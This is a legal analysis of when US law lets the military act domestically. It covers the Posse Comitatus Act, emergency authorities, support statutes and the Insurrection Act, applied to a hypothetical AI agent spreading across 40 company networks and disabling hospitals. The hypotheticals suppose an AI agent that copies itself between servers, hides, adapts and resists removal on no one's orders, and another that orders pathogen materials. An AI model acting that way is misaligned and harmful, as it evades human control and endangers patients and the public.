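He agreed with Rehnquist that troops protecting federal property are unlikely to be executing the laws, and he found nothing wrong with the military presence at federal buildings in Los Angeles. He considered a Marine's brief detention of a veteran at one of those buildings too isolated to violate the Act.

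On appeal, Shumate and colleagues complain that Breyer spent much of his opinion refuting a claim the government never made, that the Constitution lets the president ignore the Act. They argue instead that protection is not law execution. The Secret Service does not exercise the president's powers by guarding the president, they say, and a soldier who guards an immigration agent does not enforce immigration law. This argument is harder to defeat, because if guarding falls outside the prohibition, the government needs no exception and the word "expressly" is irrelevant. It is also rather different from the "constitutional exception" that the Pentagon had taught its troops.

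But the new version has its own weakness, as Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* points out. The Take Care Clause imposes a duty to execute the laws. If guarding is not executing the laws, it is hard to see how that duty could create a power to guard.

The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) described the claimed power without endorsing or rejecting it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the decision did not disturb the president's "long-asserted" authority to protect federal personnel and property with regular troops, and that presidents might now use them more often in place of the National Guard. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, doubted that the Posse Comitatus Act could limit an inherent constitutional power. He cited a congressional finding that the Act is "not a complete barrier" when the president must respond to war, insurrection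 or "other serious emergency". Just Security calls this view a basic constitutional error because Congress, acting within its own powers, may limit the president's.

I would not rely much on Alito's citation either, because a finding about the Act is a weak basis for an "express" exception to it.

Breyer's point about "expressly" is a good answer to the claim that there is a protective exception. It does not address the claim that guarding is not law enforcement, which he accepted for buildings. Whether guarding counts as law enforcement probably depends more on what the guards do to other people than on what they are guarding.

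The protective power would do little to justify military action on the 40 company networks in the example incident, because companies and private hospitals are not federal property. The argument would be stronger if the AI agent reached a veterans' hospital or a federal agency's rented servers. Officials might also argue that private hospitals support a federal function because they treat Medicare patients, but that reasoning would extend the power to most large businesses. Mirasola notes that the executive branch has never said how much evidence a president needs before deciding that military protection is necessary.

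### Emergency authority and immediate response authority

Immediate response authority and emergency authority both let someone below the president act quickly, but only emergency authority permits law enforcement. Instruction 3025.21 sets the rules for emergency authority. The Department of Defense directive *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010) grants immediate response authority.

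| | Emergency authority | Immediate response authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | A federal military commander | Commanders and responsible civilian officials of the Defense Department |
| When | A large, unexpected civil disturbance, when local authorities have lost control and nobody can get the president's approval in time | A civil authority asks for urgent help, and there is no time to get approval from above |
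| Purpose | To prevent significant loss of life or wanton destruction of property, and restore order | To save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage |
| How long | Temporarily, while the commander seeks the president's approval | Until the need ends, with a reassessment within 72 hours of the request |
| Law enforcement? | Yes | No; it may not subject civilians to compulsory military power |

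Emergency authority has a shaky legal basis. The executive branch first claimed it within months of the Posse Comitatus Act's passage, but Mirasola finds that executive branch lawyers have been remarkably inconsistent about when it applies and which part of the Constitution it comes from. Like the protective power, it is also difficult to reconcile with the Act's requirement that exceptions be "expressly" authorized.

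A civil disturbance ordinarily means violence by groups of people, so a commander's authority to respond to one is a poor fit for an incident in which software copies itself between servers. The authority might become relevant if an AI agent caused a disturbance, for example by cutting off electricity and telephones in a city for several days. Even then, a commander who could still reach Washington would have to ask for permission first.

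Immediate response authority is much more useful. If Virginia's emergency management agency asked a nearby base for help, the commander could send technicians to get a hospital's systems running again. The hospital's own request would not be enough, because a private company is not a civil authority. The technicians could not order anyone to disconnect a server. The commander would also have to reconsider the mission within 72 hours, about when officials in the example incident would be learning the cause.

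### Four possible causes

No court appears to have applied any of these grounds to a computer emergency of unknown cause, so the answers depend on analogy. These grounds also determine only whether the Act forbids an operation. Even if it does not, the team still needs legal authority for the operation.

The military purpose doctrine applies most strongly if a foreign state launched the agent. Defending the 40 networks would serve national defence, and any clues the team passed to the FBI would be an incidental benefit. But if an American had knowingly rented the Virginia servers on the foreign state's behalf, a military team that built the criminal case against that person would be investigating a civilian, which is law enforcement even though a foreign state launched the attack.

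If the culprit is a domestic criminal, the doctrine mostly does not apply. The FBI would be in charge, and without a statutory exception the military could give only indirect assistance. The main qualification is that the military may always defend its own networks. If the agent tried to enter a Navy system, sailors could block it without first finding out who sent it.

A malfunction is harder to classify, because there may be no crime and nobody to arrest. Repairing the damage would resemble disaster relief, which suits immediate response authority. But a military team that shut down servers over their owners' objections would be exercising compulsory power, which Judge Van Sickle thought the Posse Comitatus Act was meant to prevent. The government could reply that the team does not "execute the laws" if it isn't enforcing any law. The Act's text supports that reply, but the concern about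 military power over civilians weighs against it.

The hardest case is an AI agent acting on no one's orders. There is no enemy government and perhaps no one with criminal intent, but the agent may hide, adapt and resist removal as a human attacker would. The phrase "DoD function" does not require a human enemy, so executive lawyers could argue that stopping the agent is national defence. But the scale of a danger does not make it military. Soldiers who fight wildfires are helping civilian authorities, however fast the fire spreads. The argument would be much stronger if the agent were attacking military systems or trying to get control of weapons. Otherwise, this case seems closer to a malfunction than to an invasion, though a judge might well be reluctant to say so during an emergency.

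The four cases could look identical for the first two days, so the legal category of the work could depend on a fact that nobody had yet discovered. The category could also change during the work. For example, the team might see at hour 10 that the agent is receiving instructions from a server abroad, then learn at hour 40 that a customer in Ohio was controlling that server. Its work up to hour 40 would have a plausible military purpose, but continuing to trace the customer after that would be doing the FBI's job. The military purpose doctrine sets no deadline for handing over, but a team that carried on as before would have a problem with the bar on "subterfuge".

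### Would a good-faith belief in a foreign attack be enough?

A commander who wrongly thinks that a foreign state is attacking probably would not be criminally liable. Breyer held that it did not matter whether officials in Los Angeles believed that an exception applied, because ignorance of the law is no excuse. Shumate and colleagues reply that officials who follow longstanding Justice Department advice cannot be acting willfully. That dispute is about mistakes of law, since the officials knew what the troops were doing and disagreed with the judge about whether it was legal. The commander has made a mistake of fact, and even Breyer's reasoning would not obviously make that a crime.

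The military purpose doctrine depends on the purpose of an action, so a sincere belief in a foreign attack could satisfy it even if the belief turned out to be wrong. A rule that required the belief to be correct would be unworkable, because nobody could defend the country until an investigation had finished. Satisfying the doctrine does not by itself make the operation lawful.

Courts may require more than sincerity, however. The closest guidance comes from litigation over the National Guard call-up in Los Angeles. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit said that judges could at least check whether the president had made a "colorable assessment" of the facts, according to an excerpt in Reason (2025). The court relied on an older Supreme Court decision giving the executive discretion over measures "conceived in good faith" and "directly related to the quelling of the disorder". In October 2026 it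 found that the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles fell outside the "range of honest judgment", as the California governor's office reported in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Somin reads the ruling as giving presidents only limited deference.

These rulings concern a different statute, and the Supreme Court has left open how far judges may review such decisions. Alito would give the president much more discretion. He relies on an 1827 case in which the Court treated the president's decision to call out the militia as conclusive.

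If judges did apply the Ninth Circuit's approach to the example incident, an intelligence report linking the agent to a foreign military unit would probably be enough, even if the analysts later withdrew it. The mere possibility of a foreign attack probably would not be enough, because officials who do not know the cause cannot honestly say they believe it is foreign. Breyer was not persuaded by the government's similar argument in Los Angeles that it needed no actual threat.

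Officials would have a better argument if they said that identifying the agent is itself part of defence. Fighter pilots intercept unidentified aircraft before anyone knows whether the people aboard are hostile, lost or smuggling drugs. This comparison supports letting a military team help identify the agent, at least where a company has invited it in. It gives weaker support for taking control of private servers, because the Air Force guards the country's airspace every day, while the military has no similar standing role on a hospital's network.

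## Which statutes let the military help civilian agencies?

If an operation has no military purpose and the president's claimed powers do not cover it, the military needs a statute that authorizes it to do police work. Congress has passed many statutes on military help for the police. Most let the armed forces share information, lend equipment and give advice, but leave searches and arrests to civilians. A few allow more when someone has a particular kind of weapon, and of those, only the nuclear statute plainly lets troops make arrests.

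### Ordinary support

The military's ordinary powers to help civilian agencies are in chapter 15 of Title 10, much of which dates from 1981. The chapter, *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (U.S. Code, 2023), also contains section 275, the rule against soldiers' "direct participation" in police work.

**Information (section 271).** The Secretary of Defense may give civilian police any information that the military collected "during the normal course of military training or operations" and that may be relevant to a crime. Military planners must consider police needs as far as practicable, so a training flight could follow a route that suits the FBI. But a mission whose real purpose was to gather evidence would conflict with section 275. Data that a military team collected while defending a network might qualify if defending it was the team's normal work. Under the Department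 of Defense Instruction, the military may not pass on intelligence that the police could not lawfully have obtained themselves.

**Equipment (section 272).** The military may lend police its equipment, bases and research facilities. Section 275 has little effect on these loans because the police do the work themselves. In the example incident, the military could lend the FBI isolated servers for studying a captured copy of the AI agent.

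**Training and advice (section 273).** Military personnel may teach police to use and maintain equipment and give them "expert advice". The Instruction rules out "large-scale or elaborate" training, and trainers must work where a confrontation between police and civilians is unlikely. An engineer advising the FBI by video from a base would easily meet that condition. The engineer could explain how to isolate a server but could not take over the investigation.

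**Operating equipment (section 274).** The head of a federal agency that enforces drug, immigration, customs or terrorism laws may ask for military personnel to run equipment for purposes that include tracking air and sea traffic, aerial reconnaissance and communications. If the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General both approve, the military may also transport agents and run a base for them. The military may intercept ships and aircraft detected outside the country and direct them to a place civilian officials choose, which is about as close as ordinary support comes to compulsion. The forerunner of section 275 expressly barred soldiers from taking part in an "interdiction of a vessel or aircraft", but Congress dropped those words in 1988.

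Little on this list helps with a computer emergency. If officials treated the example incident as terrorism, the Army could fly FBI agents to the Virginia data centre and run a base for them there. Work on a company's network would fall under a catch-all clause, which lets military personnel operate equipment for other purposes only if they do not participate directly in a law enforcement operation. A sergeant could keep the FBI's scanning equipment running but not use it to copy a suspect's files.

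**Drugs and organized crime (section 284).** Section 284 is the broadest of the ordinary powers. When the responsible official asks, the military may help federal, state, local or tribal agencies fight drug trafficking or "transnational organized crime". It may build computer networks that link police with the military and the Guard, carry out reconnaissance, and supply linguists and intelligence analysts. Congress added planning services in December 2023. Section 275 still applies, so a military analyst could study server records that the FBI had obtained but could not search the server for more.

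The statute defines transnational organized crime as "self-perpetuating associations of individuals" who operate across borders for power or profit and meet certain other conditions. A foreign ransomware gang could easily fit this definition, but an AI agent acting on its own would not, since it is not an association of individuals. Section 284 does not specify how much evidence officials need that a gang is involved before asking for help, which would matter a good deal during the 72 hours when nobody knows the cause.

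The ban on help that would harm military readiness could be an obstacle in an AI incident, because the engineers the FBI wants to borrow might be busy protecting the military's own networks. Section 284 lets the Secretary accept short-term harm to readiness if the help is important enough, but the other ordinary powers have no such waiver.

Under section 277, a federal law enforcement agency must normally pay for support from National Guard members in Title 32 status, but "No other provision of this chapter shall apply to such support". The limits in section 275, which is in the same chapter, therefore do not apply to these troops, who are under a governor's command. On the usual view, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to them either.

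The Congressional Research Service counts the chapter among the express exceptions to the Act, but most of this help probably needed no exception, because courts would not have treated it as executing the laws. Under section 278 of the chapter, *Nonpreemption of other law*, nothing in the chapter limits any authority the executive branch had before 1 December 1981 to use the military for law enforcement. The government can therefore argue that section 275 did not prohibit anything that was lawful before then. But section 278 offers no way around the Posse Comitatus Act, which was already a century old by that date.

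### Weapons that open an exception

The emergency statutes cover crimes involving nuclear material, other weapons of mass destruction, and bombings. None of them requires the president's approval.

| | Nuclear material (18 U.S.C. 831) | Weapons of mass destruction (10 U.S.C. 282) | Bombings (10 U.S.C. 283) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 1982 | 1996 | 2015 |
| Who asks | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
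| Who approves | Secretary of Defense, after finding an emergency jointly with the Attorney General | Same | Secretary of Defense |
| What counts as an emergency | A serious threat to US interests; civilian police cannot enforce the law, and enforcement would suffer seriously without military help | A serious threat to US interests; civilian expertise is not readily available, military expertise is "necessary and critical", and enforcement would suffer seriously without it | No separate emergency test |
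| May troops search, seize or arrest? | Yes, for violations of section 831 | Generally no, with a narrow exception | Generally no, with a narrow exception |

Section 831 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to steal or misuse nuclear material, or to threaten people with it. In an emergency, the Attorney General may ask the Secretary of Defense for help, and only a few senior Justice Department officials may make the request in the Attorney General's place. The Secretary may send help "Notwithstanding section 1385", the Posse Comitatus Act, but only after finding that it will not harm readiness. Troops may then "arrest persons and conduct searches and seizures". The help must comply with "other applicable law", so the constitutional limits on searches remain.

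Congress was more cautious in section 282 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It lets the military help enforce the criminal statutes on biological weapons (section 175), chemical weapons (section 229), and the use of weapons of mass destruction (section 2332a). It requires the same finding on readiness. Troops may operate equipment to "monitor, contain, disable, or dispose of" the weapon or its elements. Regulations under the section generally may not let them make arrests, directly participate in searching for or seizing evidence, or directly collect intelligence for law enforcement.

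The regulations may relax those bans under two conditions. One is that the action is necessary "for the immediate protection of human life" and civilian police cannot take it. The other is that the action is "otherwise authorized", either by the power to deal with the weapon or by some other law. It is unclear whether one condition is enough. The phrase "under the following conditions" suggests that both must hold, but then a soldier who had to arrest someone to save lives would still need separate authority for the arrest. That would make the exception much less useful than if either condition were enough.

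One of the U.S. criminal code's companion provisions, *Requests for military assistance to enforce prohibition in certain emergencies*, lets the Attorney General request military help under section 282 to enforce section 2332a. It adds no power to search or arrest.

### An AI-assisted biological weapon

Suppose an AI chatbot helps a man in Ohio grow a dangerous pathogen, and the FBI learns that he has it. Section 282 could apply whether his instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook, because section 175 makes it a crime to produce a biological agent for use as a weapon.

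The Attorney General would ask for help, and the two departments would have to agree that there was an emergency. The condition about civilian expertise could be the hardest to meet, because the FBI has its own hazardous-materials teams and civilian laboratories can identify many pathogens. A single garage might not meet that condition, but a dozen sites in several states might, as might a pathogen that only a military laboratory could handle safely.

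If the case qualified, military specialists could enter with FBI agents, test for contamination, seal the containers and destroy the batch, while the agents arrested the man and searched his laptop. If he threatened to open a container and only soldiers in protective suits could reach him, the exception for protecting life might let them restrain him.

Section 282 would be much harder to use against the AI system. The phrase "elements of the weapon" fits a culture or a sprayer far better than a company's servers, though a government lawyer could argue that it covers the model that produced the instructions. Military analysts also could not ordinarily look through the chatbot's logs for other customers with similar plans, because that would be collecting intelligence for law enforcement. If the man had a plan but had not yet grown anything, the government would struggle to point to a threat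 "immediately posed by the weapon involved".

In a stranger case, an AI agent orders the materials itself and laboratory staff make the pathogen without realizing what it is. Section 175 punishes people who act knowingly, so there might be nobody to prosecute. The government could still argue that section 282 applies, because work "relating to the enforcement" of the law includes finding out whether anyone broke it. A court would probably accept that argument while the pathogen was still dangerous.

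If the pathogen escaped, a law from 1799 would let the military help enforce civilian quarantines, though Mirasola describes the law as covering only military installations along the coast.

### Hospitals disabled by software

If the AI agent in the example incident disabled the hospitals' medication and records systems and patients began to die, the death toll might be higher than in the garage case. Yet Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable exception for cyberattacks. Neither Chapter 15 nor the Instruction's list of laws that permit direct participation contains one. The only item on that list about the internet concerns crimes against children with a connection to the military. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no clause on military assistance.

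Section 282 does not cover an attack that uses only malicious software, even if it kills many people. The military's help must support the enforcement of one of the three criminal statutes, and the broadest of them, section 2332a, covers explosives and other destructive devices, toxic chemicals, biological agents and dangerous radiation. Officials might argue that section 282 reaches any sufficiently destructive weapon because Congress deleted the words "biological or chemical" before "weapon of mass destruction" in 2011, but that change did not remove the enforcement requirement. Section 283 mentions "infrastructure facilities", but only in connection with bombings.

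The nuclear statute is more promising in one respect, because it depends on the material involved, not the means of attack. A person who used an AI system to take over a reactor and deliberately release radioactive material could violate section 831, and troops might be able to make the arrest. The definition of "nuclear byproduct material" is broad enough to include the radioactive cobalt in some hospital radiotherapy machines, so the statute might also cover a hacker who used such a machine to injure patients. But the troops' authority would be limited to the radiation crime and would not extend to the rest of the hospital's network.

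From October 1999 to September 2004, a temporary law came closer to filling the gap by letting the Secretary of Defense help civil authorities respond to terrorism at the Attorney General's request, subject to certain conditions. That power was not tied to a particular weapon, so it might have covered a terrorist cyberattack on hospitals, though not a malfunction.

Without such a law, the military could still give ordinary support or use immediate response authority, and the president could consider the Insurrection Act. Oddly, Congress has expressly let the Army help investigate the kidnapping of a senator but has passed no similar law for an attack that shuts down dozens of hospitals.

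### How much of the general ban is left?

Mirasola argues that the Posse Comitatus Act is weaker than people suppose because Congress has authorized so many uses of troops. He cites a Defense Department list of fourteen statutory exceptions. The oldest dates from 1795, and he finds at least one more in fifteen of the next twenty-three decades. They cover subjects as varied as timber in Florida, guano islands, fisheries and attacks on cabinet members. He sees "no readily identifiable principle" connecting them, only Congress's habit of turning to the military whenever it thought civilian agencies inadequate. Some are also very broad. The law on attacks against members of Congress, the cabinet and the Supreme Court, for example, sets no limit on how much the military may do or for how long.

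The count is rough because the department's item on internet crimes against children cites one of its own instructions instead of a statute, several other items combine more than one law, and section 282 is missing. More importantly, the laws on Florida timber (1822) and guano islands (1856) are older than the Posse Comitatus Act, so Congress could not have been eroding that act's ban when it passed them, although it did leave them in force afterwards.

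The exceptions can also be read as evidence that the general ban still holds. If the military could readily enforce civilian law, Congress would have had little reason to authorize enforcement one subject at a time. The Justice Department has long held that a general authorization to support law enforcement is not "express" enough to satisfy the Posse Comitatus Act, though Mirasola finds its practice inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service notes that after the September 2001 attacks, Congress widened military help against terrorism but also reaffirmed the principle behind the Act. The weapons statutes also support this reading, because Congress gave troops broad arrest powers for nuclear crimes in 1982 but withheld them in 1996 and 2015 when it dealt with other weapons and bombings. Mirasola acknowledges that these statutes have more demanding procedures than many of the other exceptions.

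This second reading is more persuasive about the weapons statutes, whose conditions are detailed and hard to satisfy, but Mirasola is more persuasive about the law as a whole, because a president does not have to use a narrow statute when a broader power is available. That is a particular problem for cyberattacks. A statute for biological emergencies specifies who must request help, what officials must find and what troops may not do. If software disabled the hospitals, officials who wanted troops to do more than assist would have no comparable statute and would be more likely to turn to the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed inherent powers.

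## When may the president order troops to enforce the law?

The Insurrection Act is the broadest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Its main provisions, enacted between 1792 and 1871 and now found in sections 251 to 255 of Title 10, give the president four grounds for using troops inside the country. None of the four depends on a particular kind of weapon. A president who validly relies on any of them may have soldiers make arrests and carry out searches.

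Vaillancourt (2025) reported in *Stephen Miller Leading the Charge on Sinister Martial Law Moves* that the Trump administration was considering invoking the Insurrection Act, which no president had done since 1992. President Trump has also publicly threatened to "institute the INSURRECTION ACT" (Executive Functions, *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act*). He does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

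### A state asks for help (section 251)

Section 251 covers an insurrection in a state "against its government". The state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, must first ask for help. The president may then use the armed forces and call up the militia of other states, which today mainly means the National Guard.

In 1992, Governor Pete Wilson of California asked for federal troops during the Los Angeles riots, which broke out after a jury largely acquitted four police officers of beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. President George H. W. Bush sent about 3,500 soldiers and Marines and federalized the California National Guard. His proclamation also declared that the violence was obstructing federal law, which gave him a second legal basis if the riots did not amount to an insurrection against the state.

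### The courts cannot enforce federal law (section 252)

The president may use Section 252 without a state's request, even if the governor objects. Reason (2026) quotes the text, which applies when the president "considers" that "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" have made it impracticable to enforce federal law in a state "by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings". The obstruction must therefore be more than the courts can deal with, so a crime wave that prosecutors can handle would not qualify.

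Congress passed the section in 1861, at the start of the Civil War. President Cleveland relied on it in 1894, when he sent troops to Chicago during the railway strike that led to the *Debs* case. Governor John Peter Altgeld of Illinois protested that he had not asked for them, but the statute did not require a governor's request.

### People lose their rights, or a group obstructs federal law (section 253)

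Section 253 comes from the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871. It directs the president to suppress "any insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that has one of two effects. "Domestic violence" here means riots and armed disorder inside a state.

One clause of section 253 applies only when disorder hinders the law so badly that some part of the population loses a constitutional right, and the state is unable or unwilling to protect that right. President Eisenhower used section 253, along with section 252, in Little Rock in 1957. Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas had ordered the state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, and a mob later gathered to keep them out. Eisenhower sent in the 101st Airborne Division and federalized the Arkansas Guard, which removed it from Faubus's command.

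The obstruction clause applies when the group "opposes or obstructs" the execution of federal law or impedes justice under it. Taken literally, the clause is broad enough to cover two people who conspire to hide a witness from a federal court. It does not require the conspiracy to be large or violent, or the police to be unable to cope.

Few people think Congress meant that. In *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (2026), law professors Braver and Desai argue that the Act's drafting history substantially limits the president. The original 1871 wording of the obstruction clause offers some support for a narrow reading. It covered "any such" insurrection, violence, combination or conspiracy, and "such" could refer back to groups strong enough to strip people of their rights while the state did nothing.

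### What troops may do afterwards

Once a president has validly invoked the Act, troops may do ordinary police work, including arrests, searches and crowd control. They may also stand guard. Justice Alito remarked in his *Trump v. Illinois* dissent that he does not read the Act as preventing troops from protecting people and buildings.

Troops deployed under the Insurrection Act have limited powers. Section 252 lets the president use the forces he considers necessary "to enforce those laws or to suppress the rebellion", so the Act does not authorize unrelated missions. The Constitution still applies, and a soldier generally needs a warrant to search a home whenever a police officer would. The Act also does not replace civilian government with military rule. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court held that the military could not try a civilian in a state where the civilian courts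 were open.

Invoking the Insurrection Act does not guarantee that the troops will know what it allows. In Los Angeles in 1992, the president's order had lifted the Posse Comitatus Act's bar on police work, but military commanders believed the bar still applied. They turned down many requests of a kind that the Guard had accepted while under the governor's command. A military cyber team could easily make the same mistake, or wrongly assume that the order permitted everything. Its written orders would have to specify, for example, whether it could copy a company's logs for prosecutors.

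The Insurrection Act sets no end date for a deployment. The Brennan Center objects that the Act's criteria are vague and that it does not provide for review by the courts or Congress.

### Can software trigger the Act?

The wording and past uses of these statutes are documented, but how they would apply to an AI agent must be inferred, because no court appears to have applied the Act to a computer emergency.

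In the example incident, section 251 would be the hardest to use. The agent has entered the networks of 40 companies, which is not an insurrection against the government of Virginia or Ohio, and a governor's request would not make it one. The section might apply if a group trying to displace a state's government used an AI agent to seize control of the state's police communications and court systems.

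**Obstructions.** Section 252 offers a more promising basis for sending troops, because "unlawful obstructions" does not explicitly refer to people. A government lawyer could argue that an AI agent that locks investigators out of servers is obstructing enforcement of the main federal hacking statute. But the obstruction must be "unlawful", and laws bind people and organizations, so a malfunctioning program may cause enormous damage without anyone having broken the law.

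The 1861 statute also referred to "assemblages of persons". Congress dropped "of persons" when it reorganized the military statutes in 1956, but declared that the reorganization was not meant to change the law's substance. The original wording suggests that the neighbouring words were about people too, though "obstructions" can be read separately.

Even if software can be an obstruction, the president would still have to consider it impracticable to enforce the law through the courts. In the example incident, the courts are open, judges can issue warrants within hours, and most of the 40 companies would probably welcome the FBI. Not knowing whom to prosecute is different from being unable to prosecute. The government's best reply is that if the agent moved to a new server every few minutes, a warrant naming the old one would be useless by the time a judge signed it. The government's argument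 would be much stronger if the agent had disabled the computers of the federal courts and the marshals.

**Combinations and conspiracies.** Three hundred copies of an AI agent that divide up work are a combination in the everyday sense, but a conspiracy in law is an agreement between at least two people. Courts have held that someone who "agrees" only with a government informer has not conspired, because the informer never really joined the plan. One customer who launches an AI agent would probably not have a co-conspirator either, however capable the agent was.

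The phrase "domestic violence" in the Insurrection Act has meant uprisings and riots, as it has in the Constitution, which promises to protect states against it. The argument for including digital harm is that its effects can be just as serious. For example, patients could die if software disabled a hospital.

Even when section 253 briefly mentioned disasters, a disaster alone did not allow the president to use troops under it. Congress added natural disasters, epidemics, terrorist attacks and any "other condition" to the section in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. A president who relied on one of these still had to determine that it had caused domestic violence so extensive that the state could not maintain public order. Congress repealed the amendment in 2008, after the governors objected.

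Section 253 could still apply to the agent indirectly. Suppose the agent shuts off electricity in Ohio for several days and looting breaks out. The looting could be domestic violence in the ordinary sense, and the section lets the president suppress it with troops "or by any other means". The president might then argue that restoring order requires stopping the agent. That would be much more plausible than calling the agent itself violent, but the government would still have to connect each server it wanted to control with the disorder.

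**Rebellion.** Neither the Insurrection Act nor section 12406 defines "rebellion." Maurer (2025) argues in *Defining 'Rebellion' in 10 U.S.C. § 12406 and the Insurrection Act* that Congress has a duty to define precisely the conditions for using the military at home. In his first ruling on Los Angeles, in June 2025, Judge Breyer concluded that a rebellion must be armed, organized, open, and directed against the government as a whole. An AI agent hiding in rented servers is not acting openly and is armed only metaphorically. A political movement that publicly used AI systems to disable the federal government would come closer to meeting this definition.

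The result therefore depends heavily on whether there are people behind the agent, and how many.

| Cause of the incident | Best available trigger | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Section 252, or section 253 if it has helpers in the US | The courts may still be able to act against the helpers |
| Group of American criminals | Section 253, as a conspiracy | The group must obstruct federal law, not merely break it |
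| One American criminal | Section 252 | One person is not a combination, and the courts are open |
| Malfunction, or an agent acting on no one's orders | Section 252 | Perhaps nobody has acted unlawfully |

The obstacle in the second row must involve some interference with the people who enforce the law. If breaking a federal law counted as obstructing it, any two people who robbed a bank together would justify sending in the Army. An AI agent that deletes evidence or disables the FBI's systems would meet this requirement, while one that only encrypts a hospital's records might not.

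The Act probably applies only when humans are acting unlawfully. But a judge might be reluctant to rule that way while hospital patients were dying, and the phrase "unlawful obstructions" is vague enough to allow the opposite ruling.

### An order to disperse

Before using troops under the Act, the president must issue a proclamation under Section 254 ordering "the insurgents to disperse and retire peaceably to their abodes" within a limited time, which the statute does not specify. Eisenhower issued his proclamation on 23 September 1957 and sent troops to Little Rock the next day, after a crowd had gathered again.

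The proclamation's order that insurgents retire to their abodes is the clearest sign that Congress had people in mind, because software has no abode. An AI agent might read the proclamation online, and its developer might even have trained it to stop in response, but the agent would have no legal duty to obey.

A president could easily meet the formal requirement of Section 254. Bush's 1992 proclamation addressed "all persons" engaged in the violence without naming any. A president could similarly order everyone operating or assisting the AI agent to stop, which would give any human operator a chance to comply. If there was no human operator, the order would be addressed to nobody, and a court would have to decide whether that meant the Act did not apply.

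The proclamation also does not give the president power over bystanders, such as the company that owns the Virginia data centre and the other customers renting servers there. They are not insurgents, so ordering them to disconnect machines would require some authority beyond section 254.

### How far would courts defer?

The older cases come close to requiring judges to accept whatever the president decides, which would make much of the above matter less.

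The Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that deciding whether an emergency justifies calling up the militia "belongs exclusively to the President" and that his decision is conclusive. A court-martial had fined Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, for refusing to report for duty during the War of 1812. He later argued, among other things, that the legal conditions for calling up the militia had not existed. The Court reaffirmed its holding in *Luther v. Borden* (1849), a case about two rival governments of Rhode Island.

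*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) gave the courts a larger role. Governor Ross Sterling of Texas had declared martial law and used the state's Guard to restrict oil production, even though a federal court had temporarily blocked the state from enforcing its limits on the plaintiffs' wells. The Supreme Court repeated that the executive's decision to call for troops was conclusive. But it held that judges could decide whether the measures that followed went too far, while allowing the executive a "range of honest judgment". The Court ruled against Sterling because no disorder in the oil fields had made his measures necessary.

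Judges have recently had to apply these precedents to protests. In June 2025, the government argued that courts could not review its decision to federalize the California Guard under section 12406 at all. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the Constitution gives Congress the power to decide when the militia may enter federal service, so the president was exercising a power that Congress had granted and could limit. Courts routinely interpret statutory limits, and refusing to do so here would systematically favour the president over Congress.

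The same court nonetheless decided that its review had to be "highly deferential" and let the deployment continue on that basis. In the violence the court described, protesters used large dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal garage, and a thrown object shattered an officer's wrist.

In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a case about troops in Portland, the Ninth Circuit was again highly deferential to the president, over a dissent. In December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted that courts in the circuit had to use this standard for section 12406. Even under that standard, it ordered the administration to return control of the California Guard to the governor.

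Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, agrees with the Ninth Circuit's October 2026 ruling against the president but thinks its standard is wrong. The court said that the history of the deployment statutes supported deference, and he argues that this history weighs against it. His larger concern is the Insurrection Act. In a longer article, which Ilya Somin summarized for Reason in January 2026, Braver argues that courts owe the president substantial deference under only one of the Act's four triggers, section 252. Under the other three, he thinks judges should decide for themselves whether the trigger has been met. If it has, they could give the president some leeway on whether troops are needed.

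The wording fits this division well. Section 252 applies whenever the president "considers" that its conditions exist, while section 251 applies when "there is" an insurrection and section 253 applies "if" the disorder has certain effects. Sections 251 and 253 mention what the president considers necessary only when describing the response.

The order in which Congress passed the laws also supports Braver's argument. The 1795 law that the Court interpreted in *Mott* did not make obstruction of federal law depend on the president's judgment. Congress added "in the judgment of the President" in 1861, and those words would have been unnecessary if *Mott* had already made every such decision conclusive.

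*Mott* is the main difficulty for Braver's view. The part of the 1795 law at issue there covered invasions, and it did not make the existence of an invasion depend on the president's judgment either, yet the Court deferred to him. Braver's approach is also nearly the opposite of the Court's in *Sterling*, which left the existence of the emergency to the executive and reviewed the response. His supporters can answer that an invasion is a special case and that *Sterling* was about a governor, whose powers did not come from the Insurrection Act. These distinctions are fair, but a lower court might hesitate to rely on them until the Supreme Court does.

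The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Illinois* expressly declined to say whether courts may review a president's findings "under §12406(3) or any other statute". In dissent, Justice Alito argued for deference. He pointed out that the Court has never overruled or narrowed *Mott*, and he thought that even if *Mott* did not settle the case, a single district judge should give the president's determination "a modicum of deference". He also argued that deciding whether the country can spare troops for a domestic mission requires a survey of all its military needs, which only the president and his subordinates can carry out. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the president would have great discretion in judging whether the regular military was adequate, and noted that Illinois accepted this.

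Defenders of the Act add that its record is reassuring. *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group that favours lower immigration, notes that constitutional democracy has survived since opponents made similar accusations a century and a half ago. It calls the current warnings "preposterous". Past presidents did mostly use the Act with restraint, but that record is less useful for deciding what a court should do when a president does not. Somin disagrees with the centre and would require the government to prove that the emergency exists.

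Braver seems to read the statutes more accurately, though precedent seems to favor Alito. Lawfare expects courts to scrutinize *Mott* again if anyone challenges an invocation of the Insurrection Act, and suggests that their reading of *Mott* may decide the case.

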